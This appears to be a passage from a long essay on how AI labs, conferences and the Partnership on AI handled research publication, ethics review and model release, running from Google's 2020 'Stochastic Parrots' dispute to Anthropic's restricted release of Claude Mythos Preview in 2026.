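On publication, Dean promised researchers firmer guidance about Google's research goals and priorities. A source at Google told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts. Gebru had asked for a process that let authors know who had judged their work. Earlier consultation might spare researchers a last-minute order like Kacholia's, but it also gave product teams more say over research that might criticise their products.

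On the same day, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, whom it had suspended in January. It accused her of taking confidential documents out of the company. Sources told Simonite that she had used a program to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, and her lawyers linked the dismissal to her complaints about race and gender. Bengio later left for Apple. The conference that had published "Stochastic Parrots" dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, an academic in Canada who studies AI's effects on society, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. In May, Dean admitted that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

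### Telling caution from suppression

In January 2020 Google withheld the weights of its chatbot Meena, citing safety and bias. Ten months later it told its researchers to withdraw a paper on the dangers of language models. Shevlane connects the two kinds of decision through pre-publication review, which probably helps to explain why companies were better than universities at withholding risky models, but which also let them block critical research. A company that gave up the power to block papers would have been much less able to enforce caution about models.

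What a company withholds gives some indication of its motive. Somebody can use a model's weights to produce spam, so withholding them may prevent harm directly. "Stochastic Parrots" mostly summarised published research, and nobody suggested that a criminal could use it. Many papers fall between these extremes. A paper on extracting personal data from a language model alerts developers to a flaw but also shows attackers how to exploit it. A company that delayed such a paper could sincerely cite public safety or its own legal position, and probably both.

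Brundage and colleagues had asked for public explanations, but these help only with decisions people know about. Bender had a tenured academic post and could give the draft to a journalist. She withheld her Google co-authors' names because she feared repercussions for them. If all the authors had worked for Google, the public might never have heard of the paper. Schuett and colleagues expect that most AI companies have policies on publishing potentially harmful findings but keep them private. They cite the research company Conjecture as one that published its policy.

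The problem arose again in 2024, when *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, without its code. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, the journal's editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity was the reason, but DeepMind, which had decided to withhold the code, had never explicitly said so.

Margaret Mitchell had tried to save "Stochastic Parrots" by telling executives that publishing it would support the case that Google could regulate itself. Some researchers later concluded the opposite. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation who had worked on bias in AI, told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". In April 2021 some founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that company researchers disclose who had vetted their papers and how, and that company laboratories set up whistleblower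 channels. With disclosure, readers of the recommendation paper would have known that its tone was not entirely the authors' choice, but only whistleblowers could help with a paper that a company had blocked entirely.

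## Conference ethics rules and the Partnership on AI's recommendations, 2020–2021

From 2020, several conferences used their influence over researchers to make authors think about the social consequences of their work. They had this influence because researchers at both companies and universities wanted their reviewers' approval. Unlike the internal reviewers at Google and DeepMind, conference reviewers usually did not work for the company that stood to gain or lose by a paper.

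### The proposal of March 2018

The idea went back to March 2018, when the Future of Computing Academy, a group of young leaders in computer science chaired by Brent Hecht, proposed a change to peer review. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later posted the proposal as a preprint, *It's Time to Do Something*. They wrote that computing researchers could no longer assume their work would do more good than harm, pointing to the erosion of privacy, threats to democracy and the effect of automation on employment.

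Gibney (2018) reported in *The ethics of computer science* that authors would have to disclose any possible negative consequences for society or risk rejection. Hecht thought that computer scientists would otherwise keep developing products blindly, and that their field might come to be grouped with oil and tobacco.

Hecht's proposal was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI did a year later with GPT-2, because he wanted authors to publish more, including the drawbacks they usually left out. Describing possible misuse does not itself prevent it, so the proposal could reduce harm only indirectly, by changing what researchers chose to do or by warning others in time.

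### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

In early 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a requirement that every submission include a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors of very theoretical papers could write that the discussion did not apply to them.

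Reviewers then answered two separate questions, which NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) set out:

- Had the authors adequately addressed the broader impact of their work? Reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially.
- Did the submission raise ethical concerns? These included methods, applications or data that reinforced unfair bias or had harm or injury as a primary purpose.

A reviewer who answered yes to the second question had to explain the concern briefly, but was not supposed to let it affect the paper's score. If the area chair, who oversaw a group of papers, shared the concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning examined the paper. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind ran this new process. The ethics reviewers gave advice, and the programme chairs and senior area chairs made the final decisions.

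NeurIPS would not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. But it reserved the right to reject one for its methods or applications, regardless of scientific quality, as Ofer pointed out at the time in a LessWrong post on the call for papers. A conference could now reject sound research because of the harm it might do, a power Shevlane had not found in the older system.

### Thirteen papers

NeurIPS used the power sparingly. Drawing on the programme chairs' analysis, Prunkl and colleagues report that only papers with strong technical reviews, 13 in total, went on to the ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues do not say what happened to the other two. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four rejections.

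The organisers first set aside papers that were likely to be rejected anyway, so 13 is not the total number of submissions that raised concerns. The conditions concerned the wording of a section and the choice of data, which authors could fix. Meeting them would not have kept a dangerous method from readers. Prunkl and colleagues do not describe the four rejected papers, so it is unclear from their account whether NeurIPS rejected any of them because of how other people might use the results.

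Conferences on networks and computer security had already tried something similar. In 2015 reviewers for one of them, SIGCOMM, disagreed over a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After long debates, SIGCOMM published the paper with a note at the top flagging the ethical problem. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from this that a conference has trouble enforcing a norm its members have not agreed on. AI researchers had even less agreement on such norms than researchers in these fields did.

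### What 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. To find out how many authors had declined to write one, the researchers counted everything over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They judged that 185 papers, about 10%, had in effect opted out, though 74 of the short statements were hard to classify.

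Authors' willingness to write a statement depended mostly on their subject. They opted out in a quarter of papers on theory, compared with 2% of those on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Employers made less difference. Authors opted out in 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely corporate ones, though the second figure represents only eight papers. Within applications, statements in language processing papers averaged 223 words, excluding one exceptionally long statement, while those in computer vision papers averaged 166. The shorter vision statements are surprising because the field includes face recognition, which was already under heavy criticism for its use in surveillance.

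The exceptionally long statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed in detail how people might misuse the model, how the model treated different groups unfairly and how much energy it used. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. Several other statements consisted only of the words "Not applicable". One paper's authors conceded that their method carried risk but did not say what it was.

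Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors were candid about harm by counting words. They found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, and synonyms of "strength" outnumbered those of "limitation" by about two to one. They call this measure crude, and it is, because an author who writes that a method could help doctors has described a benefit without using any of the listed words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, whose study Ashurst and colleagues summarise, found a similar tendency when they analysed the themes of 300 statements and how specific and certain the authors were. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only in passing or stated that there were none. The most common concerns were bias (24% of the sample), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), while 10% mentioned the environment and 6% mentioned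 effects on labour.

Deliberate misuse, which had prompted the GPT-2 decision, seems to have been a smaller concern. The word "privacy" occurred 403 times across all the statements, and "malicious" occurred 113 times. Authors could describe misuse in other words, and bias or unreliability may have been the more likely problem for most papers.

In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, also cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the task, and just under half had spent less than one. That is very little time for a question that OpenAI had spent nine months on. About 16% had asked someone else for help. The survey went out through social media and researchers' online channels, so people with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to answer.

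### Objections to the statements, and replies

Authors wrote their statements after they had finished the research. Medical ethics boards and grant-making bodies review projects before they begin, but by the time a paper reaches a conference, little can be changed except the text. It is often also too late to prevent publication, because many authors post preprints. OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper online in May 2020, before the NeurIPS deadline of June 5, and the paper later won one of the conference's best paper awards. If the reviewers had rejected it as too dangerous, anyone who wanted to copy the model would already have had the paper for months.

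Defenders partly answered this criticism by arguing that researchers who expect to write about consequences may think about them earlier and choose their next project differently. Prunkl and colleagues hoped the requirement could eventually produce a generation of researchers who steered their work towards useful ends, but one year of statements could not show whether that would happen.

Prunkl and colleagues also question whether computer scientists have the expertise to assess the ethics of their work. They observe that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a section on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible, so it is odd to expect computer scientists to write one on ethics. They cite an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their proposed projects when applying for a British grant. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned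 future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some said later that they had felt "out of their depth". They were writing before their research began, so asking earlier does not solve the problem by itself. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

Defenders could reply that researchers know more than anyone else about what their own method can do and where it fails. Even an amateurish statement may alert a sociologist or a regulator to something they would otherwise have learned years later. This is a good reason to ask authors about limitations and likely applications, but a weaker reason to ask them to predict effects on society, which many of the statements tried to do.

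Authors also had reasons to write bland statements, since they got no credit for probing ones, and alarming ones might worry reviewers or employers. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that in many ways the process encouraged authors to do as little as possible. About 13% of the papers had at least one author at Google, which had begun its "sensitive topics" review that year. About a third of all papers had authors from both companies and universities, so corporate caution could affect academic authors too.

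Some researchers objected on principle. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe two camps. Atomists think that scientists should establish facts and let policymakers decide what to do with them. They see compulsory ethics statements as an attack on academic freedom, and they doubt that experts can agree on moral questions well enough to decide what gets published. Holists think that values shape research whether or not anyone admits it, and that people who understand a technology first have a duty to warn the public. Greene and colleagues, who say their own views range across this spectrum, wanted the two sides to argue more politely because the dispute had at times descended into name-calling.

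The atomists' division of labour works only if somebody else assesses AI research for harm. In 2020 no regulator was doing this, and policymakers who wanted to would have depended on researchers to tell them where to look. But the atomists were right that a conference has no special authority on moral questions, and its ethics reviewers' record the following year gave their view some support.

### The checklist of 2021

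NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 chairs had concluded from a survey that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. Authors now had to complete a checklist on matters such as whether others could reproduce their experiments and whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could discuss these effects anywhere in the paper, and *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes the discussion as encouraged but no longer required.

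The new question was better in that it asked directly about harm. Some authors in 2020 had apparently taken "broader impact" in the sense used by the US National Science Foundation, which asks grant applicants to describe the benefits of their research. However, the discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with more results. The discussions also became harder to study, since authors no longer had to put them in a separate section.

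At the same time, NeurIPS expanded its ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) write in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the aim was to educate authors rather than police them. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper, including papers likely to be rejected on technical grounds. Samy Bengio, who had been Timnit Gebru's manager at Google, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji chaired the process.

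NAACL, a conference on language processing, also introduced an ethics review in 2021. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, was one of its two ethics chairs. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) gives the results of the review. The table compares them with the results from NeurIPS. The NeurIPS figure for 2020 covers only papers with strong technical reviews.

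| Conference | Papers sent for ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 7, of which 6 finally got in | 1 (the seventh) |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 8, all of which finally got in | 1 |

In 2021, NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions and rejected one over ethical concerns, because the chairs decided that its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. A separate track for datasets, which joined the ethics review process late, rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. Ethics reviewers most often asked authors to discuss a problem in the text, but sometimes requested further experiments, a different dataset or limits on the distribution of code or data. Such limits resembled what OpenAI had done with GPT-2, except that the suggestion came from outside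 the authors' organisation.

### How far reviewers agreed

The new process depended on ordinary reviewers to notice problems, and they rarely noticed the same ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. As an experiment that year, NeurIPS also had two independent committees each review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. Random selection would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 of a paper (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, although whether a given paper was flagged still depended largely on luck.

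The percentages that Bengio and colleagues give imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed on about 26%. Both saw a problem in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%. Other reviewers had wrongly flagged some papers for ethics review because they disliked the work or because the results were badly presented. They also failed to flag some papers that needed ethics review. Late in the process, the chairs had to search all the submissions for keywords to find papers that generated faces or voices, or that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

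This is weak support for giving conferences more power to reject research. Authors can fairly complain if their paper fails because one of several reviewers happened to tick a box. Better guidance would help, as Bengio and colleagues recommended, and part of the problem came from a form that wrongly listed plagiarism as an ethical issue. But the ethics reviewers, whom NeurIPS had chosen for their expertise, disagreed with one another, which suggests that some of the inconsistency came from the questions themselves.

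The NAACL chairs wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that ethics review was highly valuable but very difficult to do well in its current form. They thought that as much of it as possible should take place before authors submit a paper, and that a conference committee was not the best group to do it.

### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

NeurIPS has kept its 2021 arrangement and made it more formal. It drafted a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and published the code in 2023. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions. The rate in 2021 was about 2.9%.

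In 2026 authors must follow the code and include the checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit. According to the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, papers without it face rejection before review. An impact statement is still not compulsory. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2025) said that they need not include a "broader impacts" section but should still consider possible negative effects. In the 2026 track for evaluations and datasets, authors may put a broader impact statement in an appendix.

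Authors therefore have to answer the question about harm, but "no" is usually an acceptable answer. In its reviewing guidelines for the same track, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors who are frank about limitations and possible harm. This removes one reason for authors to hide a risk, but it also lets those who would rather not think about harm comply in a few seconds.

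### The Partnership on AI's consultation

While the conferences experimented, the Partnership on AI was trying to write advice for the whole field. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership in 2016, and others joined later. Its staff had helped organise the dinner on checks for malicious use in February or March 2019 (accounts differ).

Over the next two years, the Partnership held workshops and smaller meetings, and studied how biologists had handled the bird flu papers and how security researchers had disclosed flaws in computer chips. One workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2020. The Partnership's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* lists a panel there on ethical oversight in peer review, with Hecht and Gabriel among the speakers.

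The Partnership on AI described on its project page how careful researchers could lose out if they acted alone. A conference that required open data might reject a team's paper because the team had withheld its training data for safety. A talented young researcher might avoid employers with strict review, because publishing everything is better for a career.

Researchers who delay a paper risk losing the credit to somebody else, and the Partnership suggested two ways to protect them. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's file that reveals nothing about its contents. When they released the paper later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had existed on the earlier date. Alternatively, a journal could accept a paper and hold it until an agreed day. Neither method would help much unless employers and rivals recognised the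 earlier date, so the Partnership expected that both would need coordination across the field.

### The six recommendations of May 2021

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on May 6, 2021, the Partnership on AI asked three groups to consider "downstream consequences", meaning the effects on society once other people apply the research.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more in each paper: what it contributes and why, its possible consequences, and the computing power used |
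| Individual researchers | 2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier, starting when a team is choosing its ideas |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who point out negative consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Judge, as part of peer review, how well authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate review to evaluate the risks themselves |

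Several of these recommendations responded to problems at NeurIPS. Impact statements there had been generic, so the Partnership advised authors to discuss only what their own paper made newly possible and to cite other work for the general dangers. A small improvement might need one sentence, and a breakthrough a long discussion. Papers would then not have to repeat the same warnings about, for example, the misuse of face recognition. The Partnership admitted that authors could avoid discussing their work's impact by playing down its importance.

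Authors will not describe a serious risk if doing so can get their paper rejected. The Partnership's fifth and sixth recommendations therefore asked ordinary reviewers to judge only how thoroughly the authors had thought about consequences, and a separate panel from several disciplines to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The panel was not to rely only on the risks the authors had listed. If it found a serious one, it could look for a way to publish safely, by removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The separation is sensible in principle, but both groups would read the same statement, so a frank author would still be identifying risks for the panel to judge.

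Reporting computing power helped others to reproduce the work and estimate its environmental cost. It also indicated how expensive it would be for a malicious group to train a similar model, though such a group could use the same figure. The Partnership acknowledged a similar danger in discussions of misuse, which might suggest harmful uses to readers. It suggested that authors could submit such passages to reviewers and remove them before publication.

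The Partnership left other ideas out of its six recommendations. It thought the field might sort research into risk levels, as biologists do, or set up an advisory body like the American biosecurity panel that had considered the bird flu papers. It was cautious about that model because the panel had changed its recommendation after seeing revised text, and nobody knew whether scientists would have followed the first one. It also proposed that authors disclose any changes their employer had made to a paper, apparently with Google's recent troubles in mind, but could not say how anyone would enforce this.

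Nobody could enforce the six recommendations either, because the Partnership had no power over researchers, companies or conferences. It stated that the document did not represent the views of any particular member. Staff of Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook and Microsoft had contributed text or comments without committing their employers to anything. The advice broadly matched what most researchers had told Zhang and colleagues in 2019, but the document named no organisation that had promised to follow it.

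NeurIPS came closest to the Partnership's advice for conferences, but it had set up its ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, before the recommendations came out. The Partnership praised the checklist as a step forward, so on this point it was following NeurIPS. The *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit language-processing work to ACL Rolling Review, is largely based on the NeurIPS version. The advice to research leaders is much harder to trace because, as the Partnership noted, companies with internal reviews rarely published the details. Outsiders could not tell which of them had begun to examine research earlier or to thank the people who found problems with it.

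## How AI companies' publication and release practices changed after 2021

While the Partnership on AI was finishing its recommendations, some of the people behind GPT-2 and its release were founding Anthropic. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, left in December 2020. A few months later he emerged as a co-founder, along with Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former colleagues, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's research director in 2019, when he insisted that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*. Anthropic was therefore operating by the last months of 2021, but it explained its publication policy later.

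### Anthropic's rule on capabilities research

Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" (*Core views on AI safety*, 2023). The same document describes two other kinds of research at the company. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work.

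This went further than withholding weights. OpenAI had withheld the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models but published papers on how it built them, and Connor Leahy thought the GPT-3 paper did more harm than access to the model. Anthropic's founders knew the effect such papers could have. Several of them had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with size and data, and the same team had led the work on GPT-3.

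Anthropic acknowledges that the line between safety and capabilities research is blurred. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and also easier to sell, and people in AI safety still argue over whether that was safety research. A company that cared only about trade secrets could adopt the same rule on capabilities.

Anthropic's handling of its first model is better evidence of its motives, because holding the model back put the company at a disadvantage. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the attention. Anthropic held Claude back only until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, then began to deploy it.

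### Papers without the method

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives test results but omits the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built and the training method. The GPT-3 paper had covered most of this. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, and said it planned to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

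Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for OpenAI to share less of its research, and that safety would matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. The OpenAI Charter had predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing, but by Sutskever's account, competition did so first.

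Google made a similar change. In February 2023, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, the Washington Post reported that May. In April 2023, Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder to get. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors.

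An employee also told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4. The employee said the company had stopped another paper, which exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. These accounts are anonymous, like many of those about Google in 2020. The six-month delay is a more ordinary kind of secrecy than the kind at issue in the earlier disputes over "sensitive topics", because it gives product teams a head start and doesn't require anyone to claim that a paper is dangerous.

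The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall from 58 comes from harder questions and a different group of companies, including some new ones. The index also gives credit for explaining policies to customers, which is different from publishing research. Training data and computing power, which rivals would most like to know about, were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

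### The spread of open weights

Companies published less about their methods, but some released more models. In May 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) announced OPT, a family of language models whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Researchers could apply for access to the largest version, and anyone could download the smaller ones. The computing power needed to train a model like GPT-3 had protected it from replication for about two years.

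Meta also restricted its next family, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. The leak mattered because the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size. The smaller LLaMA models could also run on a hobbyist's graphics card, unlike GPT-3. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. NVIDIA had been in a similar position in 2019, when it published code that helped customers train models on its chips.

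In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release by training it further on biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a service, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology.

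This test was more realistic than most of those OpenAI ran on GPT-2, since anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. But OpenAI judged the new release partly by comparing it with models already available, as it had with the successive sizes of GPT-2.

By July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had come close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model had unsettled Silicon Valley. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic did not. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that companies with closed models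 stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objected to dangerous ones because developers can hardly monitor their use or enforce safeguards, and cannot withdraw the weights. He wanted safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, citing a virus that someone might make quickly but that would take years to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe had made much the same argument about remedies in 2020.

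The Next Web quotes a critic who thought Anthropic was reluctant about open weights because they compete "with their corporate economic strategy". They clearly do, but Amodei's point about withdrawal is true regardless, and his proposed tests would apply to Anthropic's models too. The tests could still favour large companies that can afford them, although he would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

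### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Anthropic's Claude Mythos through a leaked draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a badly configured website. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, but would let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme.

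No outside rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the company explains that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. It considered such risks from the model low overall. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them.

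Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The table gives prices per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Who could use it at launch | Restrictions | Price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Project Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations | Cybersecurity work only | $25 / $125, after free credits |
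| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The public | A weaker model answers risky requests | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Same model as Fable 5, without its cybersecurity safeguards | $10 / $50 |

Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests. The older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead when the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict at first, so they also caught harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic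 thought it was probably impossible to prevent every such trick, and it kept records of all use for 30 days to help catch them.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different permissions, unlike the successive versions of GPT-2. This is what Shevlane meant by structured access. Anthropic could also withdraw them, and did so for about two weeks from mid-June because of US export controls (Fortune, 2026).

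Other releases have followed this pattern. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply.

### The evidence of danger

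OpenAI's evidence in February 2019 was impressive samples and a list of possible misuses, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

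The makers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them, so outsiders could check the claims without gaining a usable attack. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, as the Partnership on AI had suggested for delayed papers. A company withholding a text generator cannot offer this kind of proof.

The size of the advance was less certain. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The UK AI Security Institute also found an improvement in its own tests, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

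Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

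Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a user who said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, with simpler instructions. That supports some of Anthropic's concern, because a tool that requires less skill helps less capable attackers, and withholding a model is most likely to stop those attackers. Epoch AI concluded that if Mythos had been widely available, everyone would probably have had to fix software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. OpenAI had no comparable evidence for GPT-2, even after studying it for nine months.

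### Early access and the time it bought

In 2019, OpenAI's four research partners could study the danger of GPT-2 but could not remove it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintained important software. Most of them could fix their own products. When Anthropic later added partners, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

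Anthropic made better use of early access than OpenAI did, but its approach left smaller software makers dependent on its choice of participants. Anthropic also had business ties to some of the companies it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, all offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Stanford researchers had proposed a neutral board for early access in 2021, but five years later the developer still decided who received it.

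By mid-May, little more than five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for security work, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Epoch AI disagreed that the standard GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. It found that some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

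Whether competitors caught up with Mythos faster than with GPT-2 depends on what counts as catching up. Anyone could download a copy roughly as good as the largest GPT-2 after just over six months. OpenAI's rival to Mythos arrived sooner, but OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As with GPT-3, one company's restrictions could still work if every other company with a similar model imposed its own. They would stop working if someone released an equally capable open-weight model, and in April Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon.

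### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic published some of its security discoveries. In July 2026, it released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

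On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

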